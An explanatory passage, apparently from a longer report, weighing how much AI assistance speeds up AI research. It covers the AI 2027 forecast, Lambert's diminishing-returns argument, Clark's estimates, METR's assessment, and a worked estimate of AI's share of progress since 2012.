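A reader who replied to that article accepts that research is messy but argues that an AI better than people at all of research would also be better at the messy parts. AI 2027, the forecast Lambert was criticising, already allows for steep diminishing returns. It assumes the equivalent of about eight million AI workers but only a 25-fold increase in the pace of progress. However, the reply doesn't show that an AI better than people at all of research is close, and the reader considers some of the forecast's numbers too aggressive.

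Clark and Anthropic argue that AI can speed up progress without brilliant ideas, because researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and inventions like the Transformer come years apart. Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but sees at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 it could build its own successor without human involvement.

METR's assessment is consistent with Lambert's argument about growing losses, because a company can gain a lot from its first few thousand agents and much less from the next million.

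### How much progress since 2012 this explains

AI research assistance is too recent to explain much of machine learning's pace since 2012. People designed AlexNet and the Transformer, and Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate part of the work, searched for better architectures and settings. Lambert recalls the excitement around it but says that it never changed a researcher's job.

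A generous estimate would assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 throughout the year to November 2026, and that progress would otherwise have been steady since 2012. AI would then have added 0.7 years' worth of progress to the 14 years' worth that people would have made without it. That would be about 5% of the total since 2012, but about 40% of the progress in the latest year. Both figures apply METR's tentative estimate for one company to the whole field, and other developers may have gained less.
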